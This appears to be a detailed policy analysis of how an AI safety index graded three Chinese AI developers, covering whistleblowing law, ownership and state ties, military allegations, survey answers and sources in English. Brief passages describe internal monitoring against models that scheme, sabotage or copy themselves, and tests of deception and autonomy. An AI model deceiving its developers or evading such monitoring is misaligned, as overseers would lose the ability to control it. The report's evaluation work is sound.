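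In November the company fired the employee as well, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. It also fired ten colleagues who had publicised the case. The following month, a vice president who had resigned over the scandal sued her for defamation, denying he had ignored her complaint.

Reviewers counted this against Alibaba Cloud, and it is relevant to whether staff there would trust a promise of protection. But the case did not involve AI, and the dismissal happened four and a half years before the panel graded the company. Under the institute's own advice, it should have counted half as much as a recent case.

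#### How reviewers treated an empty record

Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. On the grading scale, an F means a company has no credible system of accountability, and a D means it has a weak one with limited channels for reporting. A company that shows reviewers no channel fits the description of an F, which supports the stricter reading.

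A lack of reported retaliation is also weak evidence of a healthy culture. Graders learn of retaliation only if someone makes it public, and they don't see the concerns that staff were too afraid to raise. The Alibaba employee's case is known because she went public after reporting internally had failed.

Alibaba has the worst known record of the three Chinese companies but got the best governance grade, a D- against an F for the other two. Any explanation is a guess, but its code of ethics is the obvious difference in its favour.

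Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received better governance grades in winter 2025, but their whistleblowing policies can't account for the drop since then. In a separate table of scores for that edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave them the same marks on all 29 criteria as it did in 2026. That points to stricter marking, though progress at Anthropic and Meta may also have made an empty entry look worse by comparison.

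### Reporting inside the company

The Future of Life Institute covers Chinese law in one sentence of its governance sheet, telling reviewers that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, "especially in the area of AI safety". This is right about AI, and China has no general whistleblower statute, but several laws and regulations offer some protection. How much they offer depends on where an employee reports a concern.

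Chinese law does not stop an AI developer from inviting employees to report misconduct internally, such as hiding a bad hacking-test result and releasing the model anyway. The Labour Contract Law requires employers to consult staff about workplace rules that directly affect them and to inform them of those rules. Neither duty conflicts with a good whistleblowing policy.

Official guidance even encourages such policies. In 2008 the Ministry of Finance and four other agencies issued the Basic Standard for Enterprise Internal Control, under which companies should set up a hotline, protect whistleblowers, and set deadlines for handling reports. The standard is binding for companies listed on mainland exchanges and recommended for other large and medium-sized ones.

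Z.ai and Alibaba are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Under the exchange's corporate governance code, a listed company should have a whistleblowing policy that allows confidential and anonymous reports, or explain why it has none. Z.ai may therefore have a policy that it has never shown the institute. DeepSeek is privately held and faces no such requirement.

The law protects the engineer less if the company fires her for speaking up. The employer has to prove that it had lawful grounds, for example that she seriously broke its rules. If it can't, she can ask for her job back or take twice the normal severance of one month's pay for each year worked. After three years, that would be six months' pay. For high earners, the law also caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage, which keeps the total at a level an AI company can easily afford.

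Broad company rules against spreading false information or harming the company's reputation make a whistleblower's position worse, because her employer can argue that her report broke them. Alibaba made this kind of argument in 2021. A policy that protects anyone who reports in good faith, even if the report is mistaken, would remove much of this risk. Such protection is one of the institute's criteria, and all four leading American companies got full marks on it.

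### Reporting to a regulator

Chinese law gives people a right to report many kinds of wrongdoing to the authorities. Under the Data Security Law, anyone can report a violation, and the authorities must keep the person's details confidential. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems at work. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up schemes that reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers, but employees can't enforce that instruction in court because it was addressed to officials.

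None of this fits the engineer's case well. The Work Safety Law covers workplace accidents, not harm that a model could help a stranger cause. The Data Security Law covers violations of its own rules, and hiding a hacking result may not be one. As the institute notes, no binding national rules in China explicitly address the risks of frontier AI, so she may know of a serious danger without being able to cite a broken law. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not violated the act.

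A whistleblower also has to worry about trade secrets. An unpublished test result can be a trade secret if it has commercial value and the company has taken steps to keep it confidential. Neither China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law nor the criminal provision on trade secrets explicitly exempts someone who passes such information to a regulator. In 2020, China's market regulator proposed draft rules with an exemption for staff who need to disclose a secret to protect public safety or expose a crime. US federal law has exempted confidential reports to officials since 2016.

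A Chinese court might well side with the engineer anyway. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a report to them should do the company little commercial harm. But she would bear the risk that the court wouldn't side with her, and she would be safer describing the problem than handing over the company's files. Her employer could remove most of the uncertainty by stating in its policy that confidentiality agreements don't apply to reports to the authorities.

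### Going to the press or abroad

If the engineer gives the test result to a journalist, she will probably breach her confidentiality agreement and may have to pay damages. If the result is a trade secret and the case is serious, she could also go to prison for up to three years, or up to ten if it is especially serious. Unlawfully supplying trade secrets to a foreign person or organisation, such as a foreign newspaper or safety institute, is a separate crime with a sentence of up to five years, or more in serious cases.

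A company cannot give an employee permission to disclose state secrets. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest that the authorities have classified through a legal procedure. An ordinary safety test at a private company is unlikely to qualify, but the law lists science and technology as one of its areas, and a developer that does classified work for the government will hold some state secrets.

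It is hard for an employee to tell what counts as a state secret, and the secrecy authorities decide unclear cases. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, a person can be convicted for giving foreigners a document with no secrecy marking if they should have known that it concerned national security. The usual sentence for supplying state secrets abroad is five to ten years.

The 2024 revision also added a rule on "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. The rule is addressed to state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. It is unclear whether it also covers a test result that a private developer has shared with a regulator, so an engineer who is unsure has good reason to keep quiet, regardless of her employer's whistleblowing policy.

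### Which criteria a Chinese company could meet

| What the institute looks for | Can a Chinese company do it lawfully? |
|---|---|
| A public policy that staff can easily find | Yes |
| Anonymous channels, an outside hotline, a separate route for complaints about executives | Yes, though a foreign hotline provider would have to comply with rules on sending personal data abroad |
| Confidentiality, a ban on retaliation, protection for honest mistakes | Yes |
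| Deadlines, independent and expert investigators, a right of appeal | Yes |
| Training, statistics, secure records, outside audits | Yes |
| Information on how to report to regulators | Yes, for Chinese regulators |
| Protection for internal reports of deception, poor risk management or broken safety commitments | Yes |
| Exceptions to non-disclosure agreements | In part: the company can waive its own secrets but not the state's |
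| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies | In part: the law is unclear for foreign bodies |
| Protection for disclosure to the media | In part: the company can promise not to sue or dismiss, but cannot prevent a prosecution over state secrets |

Only the last three rows, with one criterion each, face serious legal obstacles. The overall quality score is the average of the five groups, so a company with full marks on the other 26 criteria and nothing on these three would score 8.9 out of 10. Anthropic has the highest score in the index, at 5.7. It got no points for protecting disclosure to the media, and OpenAI got none for protecting reports to outside safety bodies. Secrecy law may limit what a Chinese company can promise, but Z.ai and DeepSeek promise far less than it would allow.

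One criterion depends on the company having a safety framework. All three companies lack one, so their staff cannot report breaches of it. Staff could still report a breach of the Chinese industry's safety commitments, which all three have signed, but those are so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

Describing a whistleblowing policy in the survey would help even if the policy stayed private. Google DeepMind got a C- for governance without publishing its policy and despite several complaints of retaliation. If Z.ai matched that grade, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to as much as 1.16, which is a D. Governance also covers legal structure, but Google DeepMind has no advantage there, since the institute lists both simply as for-profit companies.

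## Ownership, state ties and accountability

Z.ai trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba Cloud is part of a large listed group. The Future of Life Institute describes the structure of all three as "For-profit company", so ownership can't explain why Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance while the other two got an F. The institute lists the companies' alleged ties to the Chinese military under current harms, and there is little sign that the allegations affected the grades.

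### What the structure indicator rewards

The indicator on company structure and mandate covers whether anything legally binding would help a company put safety first when that costs money. For example, tests might show that a finished model could help attackers shut down a power grid, just as a rival is about to launch. Directors of an ordinary company who delay the release for three months to fix the model may face angry shareholders. The institute looks for arrangements that would protect them, such as a charter with a public purpose, a cap on investors' returns, or an independent body with power over the board.

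Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US legal form in which directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. It also has a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. A committee of that foundation oversees safety and security across the company.

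| Company | Structure in the grading sheet | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with an independent trust | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | C |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | C- |
| Meta | For-profit | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | D- |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | For-profit | F |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation, now owned by SpaceX | F |

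The two companies with unusual corporate structures got the best grades, but they are also the only two with a public whistleblowing policy, so it is unclear how much the structure helped. Grades among the six ordinary for-profit companies range from C- to F, and those differences must come from the whistleblowing indicators or from what reviewers already knew.

These structures can also be changed or dropped. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024, but kept describing itself as one in court for another year.

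If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, a perfect company structure would add at most 1.0 to a company's governance score and 0.17 to its overall score. The maximum gain would raise Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to a D, but DeepSeek would still get an F.

### Who owns the three companies

Z.ai's listing in January 2026 raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised the company. Z.ai's key controlling shareholders are its co-founder Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, and its chairman, Liu Debing (Caproasia, *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) lists Alibaba and Tencent among Z.ai's backers. Alibaba's cloud arm scored 0.01 points below Z.ai in the index.

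State-owned capital was also among the investors in eight funding rounds that together raised more than 8.3 billion yuan, according to a post on Webull, a share-trading platform. In March 2025, for example, a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou joined a round of over 1 billion yuan. None of this shows how many votes state investors hold today, which matters more than whether they invested.

Z.ai is under the kind of financial pressure the indicator is about. The market valued it at about $7.1 billion on its first morning of trading, according to Caixin Global (2026). By late June, Caproasia put the figure at $119 billion. The Webull post gives its revenue for the first half of 2025 as 190 million yuan (roughly $26 million). Shareholders who pay that much for a company with so little revenue expect very fast growth, and a delayed model would disappoint them.

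The Biggish, a technology news site, reports that Z.ai's prospectus warns investors about the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations. The warning concerns what oversight could cost shareholders and gives little information about who inside the company could stop a dangerous release.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a private company, in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. A founder in that position can delay a model without having to explain a bad quarter to stock market investors. But nobody outside the company can hold him to a promise to delay one, and a private company doesn't have to publish the reports on its board and shareholders that a listed company does.

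Alibaba Group is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and its structure is more unusual than the label "For-profit company" suggests. A group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. As with Anthropic's trust, a small body other than the shareholders has a large say over who the directors are. But the partners must own Alibaba shares, and the arrangement exists to preserve the company's culture and keep control with its management. It gives no one a duty to put safety first, so it probably deserves no credit under this indicator, though a reviewer should have been able to see it and decide.

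Chinese law has no direct equivalent of the public benefit corporation. It requires companies to consider the interests of employees, consumers and the public, but the duty is so general that a director could hardly rely on it to justify a costly delay. A company could go further in its articles of association, the rules for how it is run. Z.ai, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, was amending its articles in June 2026, when it asked shareholders to approve "Z.AI Co., Ltd." as its English name. It could presumably use the same procedure to create a board committee with the power to block a release.

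### Control by the Chinese state

The indicator covers a company's internal constraints but omits many of the external constraints on Chinese companies, as well as some arrangements that are partly internal and partly external.

Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and party rules call for one wherever a firm has at least three party members. Alibaba has had a party committee for years. In a private company, such a unit is supposed to see that the firm follows the law and party policy, but it lacks the formal role in big decisions that party units have in state-owned firms. How much influence it has over an AI developer is very hard to judge from outside.

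In January 2023 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, took a 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Investors call such holdings "golden shares" because a tiny stake can come with a seat on the board. This stake did not include Alibaba Cloud.

The state can also reward companies that follow its priorities. In its background notes for reviewers, the Future of Life Institute mentions subsidies, tax incentives and government purchasing, along with the penalties regulators can impose. It does so in a general introduction to Chinese regulation, and the entries on company structure include none of this.

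State control could reasonably count as real accountability. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. No trust or foundation in the West has imposed anything like that on an AI company. If Chinese officials decided a model was too dangerous to release, they could very likely stop its release.

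The same episode also supports a less flattering reading. Regulators stopped the Ant sale days after Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly criticised them. Ant's financial risks were a serious worry, but many observers also saw the decision as punishment for the speech. A state that can stop a company for good reasons can also stop it for political ones, or push it to move faster. Beijing's city government has an obvious interest in speed. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated Z.ai's listing as putting the city at the forefront of the global race in large models. An owner or sponsor who wants to win that race has much the same conflict of interest as a shareholder who wants profit.

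The governance sheet contains no case in which officials, a party committee or a state shareholder delayed a model because of how it could be misused. Such a case would settle whether state control should raise the Chinese companies' grades. Without one, higher grades don't seem justified, but it also seems wrong to treat the companies as accountable to nobody.

American companies are subject to state power too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, which had been released days earlier. The institute describes the order in the index's introduction, but its entry on Anthropic's structure covers only the company's charter and trust.

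### Alleged military ties

The military-use indicator, new in 2026, covers how far a company supplies or develops AI for armed forces, and what policies and safeguards it has for that work. Most of the evidence on the American companies and Mistral comes from contracts and partnerships that they or their customers announced, while most of the evidence on the Chinese companies comes from allegations. The institute warned reviewers that some claims were contested or unverified.

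#### Z.ai

Z.ai faces the most formal accusation that the reviewers saw. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu AI, on its Entity List. Anyone sending it goods or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that Zhipu AI and nine related companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research, but it names no contract, customer or weapon. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company poses a risk, based on specific facts that they don't have to publish. A committee drawn from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The listing therefore shows that most of the committee found the case convincing, but outsiders can't check it. Z.ai said the decision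 had no factual basis.

The institute's entry gives the number of affiliates as ten. The eleventh company in the notice is an unrelated chip-equipment maker that the department listed for a different reason.

#### DeepSeek

The institute lists three reports about DeepSeek. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. In March, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese military hospitals were using DeepSeek's models. Later, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had given China's military and intelligence services access to more than its open models.

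Only the official's claim, if true, would reveal much about DeepSeek's conduct. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so Norinco and the hospitals may never have dealt with the company. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built a tool on Meta's Llama in the same way, against Meta's terms of use. The official's claim is more serious, but the grading sheet includes no documents to support it.

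DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the allegations. As of June 2026, it was not on any US trade blacklist.

#### Alibaba

Alibaba has one documented link to the defence industry. In 2015 it co-founded a satellite-positioning company with the arms maker Norinco, and the two worked together on satellite navigation again in 2019. This work predates Qwen and has no obvious connection with it.

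In October 2025 the deputy defence secretary told Congress that Alibaba belonged on the Pentagon's list of companies that aid the Chinese military. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo which claimed that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against targets in the US. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it "completely false".

The Pentagon added Alibaba to the list on 8 June 2026, five days after the index's evidence cutoff. Its stated reason was weaker than the memo's claims. The Pentagon said that Alibaba contributes to China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*). That ministry also oversees CAICT, the institute behind the safety commitments that all three companies signed. Affiliation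 with the ministry could therefore mean oversight, military support or both.

Alibaba sued later that month, arguing that its business is commercial and has nothing to do with China's military (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). On 26 October, a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The order only stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they work with Alibaba's lobbyists (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026), and does not take Alibaba off the list.

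#### How much the indicator counted

Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon they criticised. Nothing in the published comments shows that the allegations lowered a Chinese company's grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved in current harms in the edition that added the indicator. DeepSeek got worse, but its weak benchmark results alone could explain that.

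If reviewers weighted all nine indicators in the domain equally, the gap between the best and worst possible marks for military use would change a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. Even if the allegations had lowered Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores by that much, neither company would have received a higher grade without them.

Anthropic had publicly ruled out two military uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and had refused a Pentagon demand to drop these limits. The institute lists no military-use policy for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Although Anthropic's published limits were among the clearest, it was the only company that reviewers singled out for criticism, partly because its work for the military was public.

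## Information sharing, the company survey and evidence in English

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and its chief executive called for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did none of these things. For information sharing, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D, and DeepSeek got a D-. The overall scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by 0.01.

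### The ten indicators

| Indicator | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Can a Chinese company take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Not public | Not public | Not public | Yes |
| Behaviour specification | None | None | None | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | No report | No report | No report | Unclear; built for G7 countries |
| EU Code of Practice | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Yes, if it offers models in the EU |
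| Seoul commitments | Signed, but no framework | Not signed | Not signed | Yes |
| Survey | Answered | No reply | No reply | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement | Chief executive signed | No signatures | No signatures | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Legal duties only | Legal duties only | Legal duties only | Yes |
| Leaders on extreme risk | Some statements | A few statements by staff | Hardly any | Yes, within limits set by Beijing |
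| Policy engagement | Apparently blank | Helped draft a voluntary standard | Helped draft a binding standard | Yes, but the entries centre on US and EU laws |

A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the prompt led xAI's Grok to make racially charged statements, and xAI responded by publishing its prompts. Anthropic also publishes its prompts, but without the descriptions of the tools its models can use. None of the other seven companies publishes its prompts. Doing so is probably the easiest improvement for the Chinese companies to make, because the text already exists.

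A behaviour specification takes more work to write. It sets out how the developer wants a model to act, including when instructions conflict. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long and ranks OpenAI's rules first, then those of business customers, then those of users. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one by June 2026, though Meta had promised to.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. The complaint is partly fair in this domain, because companies get no credit for publishing a model's weights under any of the ten indicators. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, but the institute lists these under existential safety. Weights can't replace a behaviour specification, though, because someone with the weights can reproduce a DeepSeek model's evasive answer but can't tell whether DeepSeek intended it.

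#### Commitments built for other countries

The G7's Hiroshima process is a voluntary questionnaire on seven areas of AI safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The three Chinese companies did not submit answers. The grading sheet notes that they are not based in a G7 country, but it cites no rule that excludes them. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are based in G7 countries, also submitted nothing.

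The EU Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so a Chinese developer could sign the code. Meta publicly refused to sign, and the sheet records no stance for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

These two indicators do little to explain the low grades. If reviewers weighted all ten equally and gave the Chinese companies nothing for these two, leaving out those two indicators would raise each company's overall score by at most about 0.05, which would not change any overall letter grade.

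Policy engagement is a less obvious case of the same problem. For American companies, the institute records who supported or opposed bills in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Act. For Chinese companies, it looks at national standards instead. DeepSeek helped draft the standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, which doesn't mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft the binding standard on labelling AI-generated content.

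These entries show that the companies were involved, but not what they wanted. A company can join a drafting group to make a standard stricter or to weaken it. Reviewers could see that Google's industry group opposed the Illinois bill, but they had no comparable information about Alibaba's part in the labelling standard.

#### Incidents and warnings

The institute gives the same text for all three Chinese companies under incident reporting. It describes their legal duty to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, but not what any of them has reported. The entry for OpenAI links to its regular reports on how people have misused its models.

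The sheet also cites OpenAI's survey response to note that the company has no written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model proves too dangerous to release. Z.ai's entry omits the company's survey answer about notifying a regulator, so reviewers who relied on this sheet would have missed a point on which Z.ai claims to do better than OpenAI.

Z.ai also stands out because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, gives the number of other signatories as more than 120,000. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by June 2026, but none of their leaders had.

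Both the statement and the survey are the institute's own, so two of the ten indicators measure whether a company cooperates with the organisation grading it. This is awkward, although it did not raise Z.ai's grade for the domain above Alibaba Cloud's.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that AI would eventually free people from work altogether and "shake society to its core". His warning was mainly about jobs rather than losing control of AI. The institute also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so Liang may stay quiet as much because of an instruction as from a lack of interest.

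DeepSeek looks no worse on this sheet than Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders have said even less. Reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for publishing a paper about its agent ROME, which the institute lists under current harms.

### How the survey works

The institute e-mailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026 and gave the evidence to the panel on 3 June, so the companies had at most about six weeks to reply. Of the 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing and seven concern outside testing before release. The remaining 12 cover internal use of new models, safety teams, frameworks and emergencies. Most are multiple choice, and companies can skip any of them. The institute asks companies not to include anything confidential because it publishes the answers in full.

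Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The winter 2025 edition also had five replies, with xAI in place of Meta. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing participation "shows that they care". But Z.ai, which answered the first survey as Zhipu AI, is still the only Chinese company that replies.

The survey asks about each company's most capable public model, but the list printed with the question is out of date, giving GLM-4.6 for Z.ai and R1 for DeepSeek. Google DeepMind said its answers were about Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Z.ai did not name a model when it said it had commissioned no outside testing. Z.ai most likely meant GLM-5, since it had reported outside testing in the previous edition, when GLM-4.6 was its flagship.

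### What Z.ai answered

Z.ai skipped nearly all the questions on whistleblowing and outside testing, so it gave substantive answers to only about a dozen of the 35.

#### Safety teams

In the survey, companies are asked to distinguish between immediate product safety and longer-term research, such as studying how a model might come to deceive its developers. Z.ai listed only its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety. This is consistent with the institute's count of technical research relevant to extreme risks, which includes no publications from Z.ai since 2023, four from Alibaba and 46 from Anthropic.

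#### Internal use

Employees often use a new model widely before its public release. If the model is prone to sabotage or to copying itself elsewhere, it could first do damage during this internal use, when it may have access to the company's own code.

Z.ai said its internal rules for this stage cover hacking, AI research, scheming and a model's awareness of its own situation. It reported these safeguards:

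- filters against misuse while the model is running
- logs of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of every internal interaction for abnormal behaviour
- live monitoring that automatically edits or replaces suspicious outputs

Z.ai did not select the option of restricting staff access to "helpful-only" models, which developers train without the usual refusals. The list of options it did select is still impressive for a company with no published framework, if accurate. But Z.ai has only ticked boxes in a survey, while OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which gives outsiders something to examine.

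#### Emergencies

Z.ai selected all five emergency measures listed in the survey. Besides the emergency plan and the tested ability to roll back a model, it said it could quickly restrict what a model can do, had held a live drill within the past year, and had 24-hour contacts at government agencies for specific risks. It added no documents or explanation.

These measures can protect people who use Z.ai's own service, but not those who run a downloaded copy of the model.

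The sheet on current harms lists Z.ai's emergency measures beside Alibaba Cloud's name. The survey appendix confirms the error, since it has a column for Z.ai and none for Alibaba Cloud. The appendix seems to contain a similar mistake, because an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in OpenAI's column as well as Google DeepMind's. The Alibaba Cloud error looks like carelessness with a very large table, not favouritism towards the company.

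#### Other answers

Another answer, probably Z.ai's judging by the table's layout, concerns a test that is especially relevant to open-weight models. The tester trains the model to be good at something dangerous, as an attacker could after downloading it. Z.ai apparently did this for deception and autonomy, but not for biology or hacking. OpenAI said it had done this for both biology and hacking with gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

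Z.ai also agreed that AI models should reason in ways people can understand, a principle that OpenAI did not select. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained. Reviewers couldn't assess the unpublished plan, and Z.ai got an F for existential safety.

### What answering is worth

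If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, getting an A rather than an F for answering the survey would add 0.4 points to a company's domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score. Z.ai may have gained less. It and Alibaba Cloud both got a D in the domain, so if the institute rounds down, their domain scores are less than 0.3 apart. Z.ai's three advantages over Alibaba Cloud (the survey, Seoul and the superintelligence statement), minus whatever Alibaba Cloud gained elsewhere in the domain, would then add less than 0.05 to its overall score relative to Alibaba Cloud's.

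The answers could also have helped in other domains. The institute praised Z.ai for "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and for reducing the risks of internal use, and the evidence for both came from the survey. Internal monitoring counts towards existential safety, but Z.ai's F there means it scored below 0.7, so its answers added less than 0.12 to its overall score through that domain. The team Z.ai described helped it get a D- for safety frameworks, but Alibaba Cloud got the same grade without replying. All this suggests that the survey added at most about 0.2 to Z.ai's overall score, and probably less than 0.1.

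It is impossible to tell whether the survey had a larger effect on the grades of the two companies that started or stopped answering it between editions, because other large changes happened too. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 when it started answering, but it had also published a new safety framework. xAI fell from a D to an F when it stopped, but its chatbot Grok had also produced sexualised images of children.

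How much a company gains from the survey depends on which questions it answers. The whistleblowing section is the longest and counts directly toward a score. It helped Google DeepMind, but Z.ai skipped it. Z.ai's candid answer on outside testing can't have helped its grade for risk assessment, but it would not have got a better grade by staying silent, since Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also got an F.

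A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that answering the survey risks publishing something awkward for little reward. The institute could change that by asking for supporting documents and giving noticeably more credit to answers that include them.

### Evidence in English

The institute says it used the same search protocols and standards of evidence for every company. In its description of the method, it doesn't say which languages its staff searched in, and it mentions no Chinese version of the survey.

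The grading sheets do cite some Chinese-language sources on rules and pledges, including the text of the Chinese industry's safety commitments, entries in the national database of standards, and the internet regulator's page on its AI Safety Governance Framework. The evidence on the companies' own conduct in the governance and information sharing sheets comes largely from English sources, such as Reuters, the *Guardian*, the *South China Morning Post* and Alibaba's old filings in the US.

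Chen's speech shows how this can skew the evidence. He gave it in China, and it reached the sheet through the *South China Morning Post*. If an Alibaba manager had said much the same to a Chinese audience with no English-language reporter in the room, the institute could easily have missed it. In its entry on Alibaba, the institute says that the company's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public, but doesn't say where its staff looked.

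It is harder to show that the institute missed something because it was only in Chinese. One possible case is the July 2025 disclosures by DeepSeek and others about the Chinese industry's commitments. The sheet on safety frameworks leaves these disclosures out, but the staff may have known about them and found them too vague to use. To settle this, someone would need to find a Chinese-language document from before June 2026 that bears directly on an indicator, and learn why the institute left it out.

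Language can't fully explain the gaps. Z.ai's prospectus is available in English, as Hong Kong requires, yet the entry on its corporate structure is just "For-profit company". A more thorough search in English would also have helped.

Yi Zeng, the panel's one member based in China, could have noticed missing evidence, but the institute doesn't reveal which domains each reviewer graded.

Even a serious language problem would have a limited effect on this domain. A published system prompt or behaviour specification would probably attract attention abroad, because developers worldwide use these models. Chinese sources are more likely to matter for incident reports, leaders' statements and policy engagement. Suppose reviewers weighted all indicators equally and gave a company no credit for these three, but would have given it an A for each after reading the Chinese evidence. Its overall score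 would rise by 0.2, which would lift Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to a D but leave DeepSeek with an F. The real effect is almost certainly smaller, because the companies already got some credit and undiscovered evidence is unlikely to merit three As.

### When silence means absence

Missing information automatically counts as zero only in the scores for whistleblowing policies. In other areas, reviewers decide how to treat it, and an empty entry rarely earns a good grade.

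Graders can reasonably count a practice as absent if they find no public evidence of it when the indicator measures publication itself. If nobody can find DeepSeek's system prompt on any official channel, DeepSeek has not shared it in any useful sense. The same goes for signatures on a public list. It is also fair to give a whistleblowing policy no credit for transparency if the public can't read it, even if the policy is excellent.

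The inference is much weaker for what happens inside a company. On internal monitoring, the institute wrote that it had found no public plan from either Z.ai or DeepSeek, but Z.ai then reported having several safeguards. The public record would be the same whether DeepSeek had those safeguards or none.

A company that ignores a direct question reveals a little more, because one with good practices has a reason to describe them. But a company might also not reply to an American campaign group because of legal caution, political pressure or the small reward. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all developers have an emergency plan, and that 60% of those with a plan would answer the survey, compared with 20% of those without. A developer that didn't answer would then have a one in three chance of having a plan. A missing reply should therefore lower a reviewer's confidence that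 a developer has a plan, but not to zero.

Cumming attributes the gap between the leading companies and the rest to "limited disclosure", weak evidence of systematic safety work and uneven use of good evaluation methods. Only the last is clearly a failure of practice. A grading sheet could separate failures of disclosure from failures of practice by marking each missing item as "published nothing", "did not reply" or "said it has none". On outside testing, Z.ai said it has none, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not reply, but all three got an F for risk assessment.

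## Chinese regulation and deference to government

Chinese law requires AI companies to label AI-generated content and report unlawful output to the authorities. As of June 2026, no binding national rule specifically required them to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. The law could therefore help the Chinese companies' grades in current harms and information sharing, but reviewers could count almost nothing in it toward existential safety. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got an F in existential safety in the two latest editions.

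### How Chinese law entered the index

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F, and explained the grades with a caveat that China had different corporate norms and, unlike the US and the UK, already regulated AI.

For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules relevant to each domain, so that they would judge Chinese companies in their own legal setting instead of expecting the voluntary pledges and public documents common in the United States and Britain. The reviewers then praised several practices that Chinese law requires.

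Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 in that edition and DeepSeek's by 0.65, which lifted both from an F to a D. The five Western companies gained only 0.11 on average, so something favoured the Chinese companies. The domain grades suggest that the legal summary, the obvious explanation, accounted for a fairly small part of the difference.

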